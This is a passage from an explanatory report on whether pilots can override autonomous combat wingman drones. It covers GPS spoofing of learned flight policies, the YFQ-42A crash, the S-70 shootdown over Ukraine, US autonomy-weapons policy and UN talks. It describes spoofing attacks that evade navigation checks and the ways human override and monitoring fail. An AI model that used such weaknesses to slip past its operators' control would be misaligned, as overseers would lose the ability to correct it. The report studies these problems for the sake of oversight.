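Spoofing, the sending of false signals, is harder to handle than jamming. A jammed receiver indicates that it has no position, so the software can switch to the inertial estimate, but a spoofed receiver gives a plausible wrong position. The software can reject a sudden jump of two kilometres because the inertial sensors measured no such movement. But if the spoofer moves the false position sideways by half a metre per second, the disagreement looks like ordinary drift, and after 20 minutes the wingman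 is 600 metres from the position that both it and its lead have for it.

### Learned policies with noisy, missing or false data

Engineers can write a rule for handling a lost satellite signal, but a learned policy may respond to bad data in ways nobody planned, especially if its training contained nothing similar.

Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, measured the effect of degraded GPS on simulated delivery drones that had to keep apart on crossing and merging routes. Every second, each drone chose to speed up, slow down or hold its speed, based on its own satellite position and the positions that others broadcast. The simulation replaced these positions with false ones a set percentage of the time.

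| Share of false pictures | Ordinary policy | Policy trained on false pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 25% | Almost no near-collisions | Almost no near-collisions |
| About 35% | Some near-collisions | Almost no near-collisions |
| 95% | About 18 per run | About 5 per run |

To train the sturdier policy, the team used a formula for the worst plausible false picture:

false picture = *S* − *κ* × sign(∇*V*)

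Here *S* is the set of numbers describing the true situation, *κ* is the largest plausible error in each number, and *V* is the policy's estimate of how well things will go. The last term is +1 for any number that improves the estimate when it rises, and −1 for any number that worsens it. In a simplified example, if a neighbour is 200 metres away, the largest plausible error is 60 metres, and more distance is better, the drone receives a distance of 140 metres.

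That makes the situation look more alarming than it is. A spoofer who wanted a collision would more likely show the neighbour at 260 metres, so the training may prepare a drone better for false alarms than for data that hides a real danger. The drones could also change only their speed, which is a much simpler choice than a wingman faces.

Tests in *ARMOR* (2025) also suggest that training can help. A conventional learned controller drifted off its path and crashed when it received false satellite signals. The hardened controller completed 88% of its missions on average across five kinds of attack and never crashed.

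A completed mission can hide the effects of a spoofing attack. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) describes an attack designed to evade the drone's navigation checks. The drones still reached their destinations, but they took needless detours and misjudged how close they were to obstacles. A flight lead who saw such a wingman arrive a little late would have no reason to step in.

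Old data can have a similar effect. In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated aircraft had to use an out-of-date map and a forward-looking sensor to avoid missile sites. When the sensor missed a change, the aircraft sometimes flew into a missile's range. A lead with a newer map could easily correct this if the link worked.

The most informative recent tests include real flights. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small aircraft that learned to intercept another aircraft using a camera. In simulation, it did better with an ideal camera than with a noisy one that had a narrow view and often missed the target. In the hardest stages, a classical steering rule with the ideal camera slightly outperformed the learned policy with the noisy one, so better data helped at least as much as more advanced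 software in those stages.

Unfamiliar situations reduced the policy's performance measurably more than some sensor faults did. It intercepted 83% of targets when chasing from behind, which was how most of its training engagements began, but only 47% when approaching at 45 degrees. At long range, its distance estimates were far outside the values it had seen in training, and the aircraft behaved erratically.

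In real flight, the aircraft pursued a moving target that existed only in software. It came within three metres in four of eight attempts and missed in two. The other two ended early because it steered away, probably after a bad position estimate. In earlier flights, the policy had received data 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second. Correcting this was one of the keys to success. The team trained more than 120 policies and reported only the one that worked in flight, so a typical policy would presumably have done worse.

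A pilot on the ground could switch off the learned controller, and two of the aircraft's behaviours suggest what that pilot should watch for. The aircraft usually flew at full throttle but slowed down when it lost track of the target, which gave an observer an unintended warning. It also turned sharply to find the target again after passing through it, because every training engagement had ended at the interception and the policy had never learned to stop.

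*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) proposes a filter that works during flight to supplement or replace robust training. The filter is a form of run-time assurance, and it too has to allow for bad position data.

### The YFQ-42A crash

A YFQ-42A crashed on 6 April 2026 without any jamming or spoofing. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) puts the crash at about 1 p.m., shortly after take-off. FLYING's *GA-ASI’s Uncrewed Fighter Crashes in California, Halting Testing* identifies the company's airfield as Gray Butte, in the Californian desert. The crash injured nobody but destroyed the aircraft.

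General Atomics stopped flying the YFQ-42A and reviewed the accident with the Air Force. They found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and engineers changed the software. Flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*. General Atomics announced the resumption a day later in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026).

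The aircraft used a new "fighter autopilot", which has to allow sharp turns without overstressing the airframe. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft business, said it had made only about 43 flights. He gave that figure after flying had resumed, so the number before the crash may have been lower. The company's standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours in almost 700,000 sorties, but it was designed for long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard.

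The new autopilot uses a method called non-linear inversion. Software of this kind generally contains a model of the aircraft. When commanded to raise the nose at a certain rate, it works backwards through the model to find the control movement that should produce that rate. If the weight or balance in the model is wrong, the software calculates the wrong control movement.

Suppose a 4,000-kilogram jet's centre of gravity is ten centimetres behind the position used by its software. The wings produce about 39,000 newtons of lift, so the error creates an unexpected nose-up moment of 39,000 × 0.1 = 3,900 newton metres. The flight controls can detect and partly correct the rotation, but at take-off speed the control surfaces have less effect and the ground is close. If the jet is instead 10% heavier than the software's figure, its true stalling speed is about 5% higher, so its minimum safe speed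 may be set too low. General Atomics hasn't disclosed the size of the miscalculation or how it caused the crash.

Forty-three flights are too few to find most faults. If a fault shows up once in 100 flights, the chance of not seeing it in 43 is 0.99<sup>43</sup>, or about 65%. In 700,000 sorties, the same fault would show up about 7,000 times. Those sorties are excellent evidence that the old autopilot is reliable, but little evidence that a new one built for different flying would be.

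In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Colonel Timothy Helfrich defended the crash as an example of "failing forward". This is a fair argument for testing early with nobody aboard, but it depends on engineers finding such faults before pilots have to fly in formation with the aircraft.

The Aviationist (2026) notes that CCAs can take off semi-autonomously. The published accounts don't establish whether mission software was directing the jet at the time, but this would have made little difference. An operator who saw the nose rising too far could have ordered the jet to level off, return or fly a different route. The mission software would have passed each command to the same autopilot, which would have carried it out using the same incorrect weight and balance data. Switching from Sidekick to Hivemind would not have fixed the fault, because Hivemind would have sent its commands to that autopilot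 too.

A stick and throttle on the ground might not have helped either, because the pilot's inputs would normally also go through the flight software. There was also very little time. A jet 100 metres up and sinking at 20 metres per second hits the ground in five seconds, and the earlier example allowed eight for a report, a decision and a new order.

The remedies for such a fault therefore lie in the lower layer or before take-off. Engineers can fit a second, simpler control program that doesn't share the first one's calculation. They can also check the jet's weight on the runway. If the engine produces 20,000 newtons of thrust and the jet accelerates at 5 metres per second squared, it weighs about 4,000 kilograms, ignoring drag. If the software assumes 3,500 kilograms, the predicted acceleration would be 5.7 metres per second squared, and a monitor or an operator could detect the mismatch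 and stop the take-off. This check would miss an error in balance.

### The S-70 over Ukraine

Russia's S-70 Okhotnik is a stealthy drone of more than 20 tonnes, designed to fly with the Su-57 fighter. On 5 October 2024, one fell near Kostyantynivka, in Ukrainian-held territory. Videos show two vapour trails and a streak that leaves the rear aircraft and hits the one in front, according to The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024). Photographs of the wreckage confirmed that it was an S-70.

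Neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian government officially explained the event, according to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. Analysts thought that the Russians had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and had shot it down to keep Ukraine from capturing it. Many reports identified the aircraft that fired as an Su-57, but Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, could not confirm the type from the video.

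A Ukrainian official initially gave a different account, saying that Ukrainian forces had shot down a Russian bomber, according to ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east*. DefenseMirror's *Russian S-70 “Okhotnik” Heavy Stealth Drone Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2024) mentions both a missile from a Ukrainian Su-27 and a faulty data link aboard the Russian aircraft. Unnamed Russian officials said the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that its escort had destroyed it for safety. Jennings points out that the wreckage included munitions, which suggests a combat mission.

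The Russian and analysts' accounts agree that control failed but differ on whether a malfunction or jamming caused it. A lost link alone doesn't fully explain the flight path, because a drone preset to return when it loses its link should have turned back towards Russian territory. This drone may have been preset to continue, its navigation may also have failed, or its flight software may have been faulty.

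If the common reading is right, the escort's pilot used a missile to end the drone's flight, which is the last form of override. This didn't require the drone to respond to commands, but it did require an armed fighter close behind. A wingman scouting 50 kilometres ahead of its lead wouldn't have one. The shot also came too late to keep Ukraine from getting the wreckage.

### Four conditions for an override

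An override works only if the order reaches the aircraft, the lead knows that something is wrong, there is time to correct it, and the flight software can carry out the correction. The chance of a successful correction is the product of the probabilities of these four conditions, each calculated assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Condition | Good conditions | Jamming |
|---|---|---|
| The link works | 0.98 | 0.60 |
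| The lead notices the error | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| There is time to correct it | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| The lower layer works | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All four | 0.61 | 0.21 |

The last row gives the chance of correcting an error, *h* in the earlier override calculation, if the lead always chooses the right correction. If the automation is right 70% of the time, a lead under the conditions in the jamming column improves the results only if he or she wrongly overrides fewer than about nine in 100 of its correct decisions. Jamming also blocks some mistaken orders, so the lead may stay below that limit without being more careful.

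In this example, a clearer display helps more than a stronger radio. Raising the lead's chance of noticing an error from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the total to 0.33, while raising the chance of a working link from 0.6 to 0.8 increases it to only 0.28. The stronger radio would help more if the link had the lower starting chance.

The lower layer rarely fails, but when it does, improving the other three conditions won't save the aircraft. *System Considerations*, a US Navy training text, notes that an uncrewed aircraft without redundant systems may need an independent flight termination system that a person can activate. Such a system can protect people on the ground only by destroying the aircraft.

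## Rules on human control and the dispute over whether override works

Pentagon policy does not require a human to approve every shot that an uncrewed aircraft takes. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before the rewrite, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the policy, and the 2023 version did not add it.

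Human judgment in this sense is broader than manual control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains it as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon will be used. US officials wrote in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons and between functions of the same weapon. A flight lead who approves each shot would presumably meet the standard, but so might a commander who set the patrol area and permitted targets before take-off. The standard therefore doesn't specify what a pilot must be able to stop.

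### What the directive requires of an override

The directive also requires the operator's display to make clear which actions the human has to perform and which the system will perform, and to give feedback on the system's status. Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions. The directive sets no time limit for a deactivation to take effect and no minimum standard for the radio link that carries the command.

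A weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator. Suppose a lead approves a shot at an aircraft that then leaves the approved area. The wingman should stop the attack or request new input, but if jamming has cut the link, it can only stop.

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), an uncrewed aircraft that lost its link could use semi-autonomous weapons only against targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 revision has no separate clause on lost contact, but it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also still allows attacks only on targets an operator has selected. Dropping the clause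 may therefore make little difference to an aircraft with no autonomous firing mode.

### Which category a wingman belongs to

The directive's categories depend on who selects the target, not on how the aircraft flies. A wingman can choose every turn of an intercept and still count as semi-autonomous if a human selects the target.

| What the wingman does | Category | Extra review by senior officials |
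|---|---|---|
| Fires only at targets the lead has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Selects a target and fires unless the lead vetoes | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, with some exceptions for defence |
| Selects a target and fires with no chance of a veto | Autonomous | Yes |
| Carries sensors but no weapons | Outside the directive | No |

Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank targets, and time the shot. General Dale White describes CCAs as carrying out the weapon sequence within limits the pilot sets, which fits this category.

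Three senior officials must approve the extra review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. An aircraft with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes also needs the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need, and a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic had urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make the reviews transparent.

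Operator-supervised weapons need no extra review when they defend crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks, or defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, provided they fire at equipment and not at people. Under this rule, a wingman could apparently shoot down a missile heading for its lead, with the lead able only to veto the shot. The Air Force's promise that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" seems to forbid this, so a formation that follows the stricter rule might lose a fighter.

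An operator may also select a group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security article by Noah Tan, raises the question of what happens if a drone swarm sets out to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. Aircraft scatter much faster than tanks. If a lead approves an attack on a flight of four and those aircraft mix with four others, the approval covers only four of the eight contacts, and the wingman can identify those four only if it has tracked them continuously.

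Tan also shows that whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend more on procedure than on engineering. Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack. In that case, a drone that could be autonomous operates as a semi-autonomous one. If a wingman's software already contains both modes, a commander could change a setting so that it acts unless vetoed instead of waiting for consent. The directive would require senior approval for that change, but the lead's display might look almost the same.

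### New orders in 2026

President Trump ordered another rewrite of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. Military AI must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. This is close to a definition of override, and it usefully includes monitoring. But the memorandum also aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the Pentagon will have to decide which tests count as unnecessary.

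In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He warned that adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. The Pentagon had not released the revision by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, so the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

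Congress may set firmer rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene in or terminate an operation, and a fail-safe that enables manual control. The fail-safe requirement could be a problem for Anduril, which built the Fury without a stick and throttle on the ground. If a recall order counts as manual control, the Fury already meets the requirement. If not, Anduril might have to add a control system it deliberately left out. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

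### Britain, the Red Cross and the UN talks

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could be either real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand. A wingman that had lost its communications link could therefore satisfy the policy even if nobody could override it, provided someone had set suitable limits.

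The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter limits, and its statement to governments, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), calls for "meaningful human control over the use of force". In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. An enemy fighter is military by nature even with a pilot inside, so air combat is probably one of the easier cases under the proposed rules. An autonomous weapon would not be allowed to attack an airliner that an enemy uses to carry troops, although a human might lawfully decide to attack it.

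The Red Cross doesn't object to software that flies the aircraft. It doesn't necessarily consider a weapon autonomous if AI is used only to navigate, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). The Red Cross and the Pentagon thus both treat the choice of target as the important distinction, but they disagree about what to allow when software makes that choice.

Governments have discussed the same line at the United Nations for more than a decade. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN expert group asked in 2025 whether humans could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target. In a September 2026 session transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey, which builds the Kızılelma, did not accept that "control" meant constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

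The group agreed on its final report that month, after the United States and Russia had forced several deletions. IANS, relaying The Washington Post, reports that one deleted provision would have required a human to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. This provision was the closest the draft came to management by consent. The two countries also removed the requirement that weapons behave predictably and reliably, and the final report omits the draft's references to explaining and tracing how a system reached a decision. The report still treats human control and judgment as necessary for compliance with international law.

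In November, a conference in Geneva gave governments two more years to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Britain, Turkey, France and Germany were among the countries preferring a non-binding accord, Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports, citing The Guardian. The UN therefore still has no rule requiring that a pilot be able to stop a wingman's attack.

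### The case for a pilot's judgment

People who want a pilot in command argue that someone close to the fight knows things that no sensor measures. For example, the wingman's software may rate a friendly aircraft as probably hostile because its radio is broken and it doesn't answer when the software tries to identify it. A lead pilot who heard the crew report radio trouble ten minutes earlier would refuse the shot at once.

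General White and Airbus both put the pilot in charge of important decisions. StrategyPage argued in 2007 that a pilot on the spot would see the situation better than a controller on the ground. A pilot also knows the rules of engagement and must answer for breaking them. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision for the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that year that the directive set out a very responsible approach. Nguyen and Horowitz, assessing the 2026 memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, discuss a policy that places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

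Being close to the fight helps only with what the lead can see or hear. When the wingman is 50 kilometres ahead, both the lead and an operator in an E-7A learn about its target through data links. The case for the fighter pilot is strongest when the pilot has separate information, as with the broken radio, and weak when the pilot sees only the wingman's own report.

### Consent without control

Critics doubt that formal approval amounts to control. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned after the September talks that weaker rules could let machines make life-and-death decisions without effective human control and with less accountability. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. That person protects the technology's reputation in the way a car's crumple zone protects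 the driver.

An automated wingman could easily leave its lead pilot responsible for an error the pilot had little chance of catching. Suppose two sensors disagree about a contact, but the display shows one clear hostile symbol and gives the pilot six seconds to approve the shot. The pilot approves, and the aircraft turns out to be friendly. The records will show investigators that the pilot approved the shot, although nothing on the display gave a reason to refuse.

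Supporters can reply that responsibility is shared, because investigators can also trace the decisions of the engineers who hid the disagreement and the commander who accepted a six-second limit. That is a good answer in principle, but the directive's review system weakens it. A wingman that waits for consent depends most heavily on the pilot, yet because it is semi-autonomous, it is exempt from the extra review by senior officials who could share the blame.

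The claim that pilots approve by habit is harder to judge. Experiments have found automation bias in professional pilots, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) list this bias among the common objections to military decision aids in *Stop Saying "AI"*. But they also argue that a criticism of one kind of system doesn't always apply to another. The US military reportedly used a chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. A wingman carries only a few missiles, so a pilot can't receive enough requests to fire for approval to become routine.

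An automated wingman can also request approval for many things besides weapons use. A lead who has approved 40 route changes with the same button might press it to approve a shot before reading the request. Designers can reduce this risk by giving weapons a separate control and letting the software change routes without approval. With fewer requests, the lead could consider each one more carefully.

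### Waiting and losing

Some officials think the larger danger is that the human will be too slow. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told The New York Times in 2023 that requiring people to make individual decisions could be the difference between winning and losing. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that experts expected faster computing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles. John Bolton, a former US national security adviser, went further in November 2026 and doubted that piloted aircraft would still be necessary if the drones were good enough.

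The speed of software such as ALPHA makes this plausible for manoeuvres, but consent rules generally don't require manoeuvres to wait for approval. Decisions to fire allow more time. Suppose the wingman can fire effectively from 45 kilometres and its opponent from 40, and they are closing at 500 metres per second. The wingman can then fire ten seconds before its opponent can. If the lead takes eight seconds to approve the shot, the wingman loses most of that advantage but can still fire first. If two wingmen ask at once and the lead answers them one at a time, the second gets its answer after 16 seconds, six seconds after its opponent could have fired.

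The lead can avoid the queue by approving an attack on the whole enemy flight in advance. The directive allows this, and a human still makes the decision, but the wingmen don't have to wait for a second one. However, the decision is older by the time they act on it, and the lead needs a working link to withdraw it. Wood and colleagues treat the control of swarms separately from other autonomous weapons, which is useful here because a human may well be a bottleneck for 100 small drones but not for two jets.

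### Jamming and delegation

Jamming gives a different reason to delegate, because it can stop a pilot's answer from reaching the wingman, however quickly the pilot responds. The Congressional Research Service names operating without communications as the main expected benefit of autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine offers some evidence that jamming pushes armies to delegate. Software takes over many drones for the last 500 metres of their approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A small drone flying at 40 metres per second covers that distance in about 12 seconds.

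But most of that delegation is narrow. If an operator picks a vehicle and the software follows it after the link fails, the operator has still selected the target, much as a fighter pilot does before firing a self-guiding missile. Letting the software find a new target is a much larger step. Just Security, citing Ukrainian intelligence, reports that Russia's V2U drone can do this. In July 2026, a drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators concluded that operators had directed it to the site but that the drone had selected its exact target, apparently some propane tanks.

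The need to operate through jamming is a stronger reason to let a wingman continue an approved attack than to let it start a new one. A jet that can't start a new attack without a link can still search, manoeuvre to defend itself, and relay what it finds when contact returns. Whether this is enough depends on how often the link fails and how many new targets appear while it is down.

### The evidence each claim needs

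People on every side of the dispute make claims that researchers could test, but the military has most of the data needed, and very little of it is public.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The lead judges better than the software | Errors the lead corrects and good decisions the lead spoils, compared with the same software left alone | Results from volunteers at desktop simulators, but none from pilots commanding CCAs |
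| Leads approve by habit | Share of planted errors the lead refuses, and time spent on each request | Studies of airline and helicopter pilots, but no veto rates for CCAs |
| Waiting for a human loses fights | The same simulated battles with consent, with a veto period and with no human | General reaction times and the speed of some software, but no such comparison |
| Jamming makes delegation necessary | Mission results without a link, with and without freedom to choose new targets | A description of DARPA's CODE tests, without success rates |
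| The lead can fairly take the blame | A recording of what the display showed and how long the lead had | General descriptions of displays, but no recordings |

A veto rate alone would prove little, because if leads refused only one request in 1,000, the software might be excellent or the leads might not be reading the requests. Researchers can tell which is true by planting errors in simulated missions, but they need to plant a fair number. A lead who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to 14% of such errors, at the 95% confidence level.

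Reaction times are also easy to misread, because the time from a warning light to a button press measures how fast a pilot can agree, and a pilot who approves by habit will do well on it. A better measure is how long the pilot takes to find a reason to refuse. If that takes 12 seconds and the software allows six, the lead pilot will rarely have enough time to use the veto well.

The Senate bill would help with part of this by requiring records of the data and logic behind each target selection and setting up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators could use those records to explain what the software did, but to judge the pilot they would also need a recording of the display, which Liang doesn't list among the bill's requirements.

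Militaries have good reasons to keep some of these figures secret. An enemy who knew how long a lead takes to answer could time an attack to arrive before the answer, and one who knew how the wingman is set to act when it loses its link could exploit that. The Air Force would reveal much less by publishing the share of planted errors that pilots catch in a simulator, especially as an average for a whole squadron.
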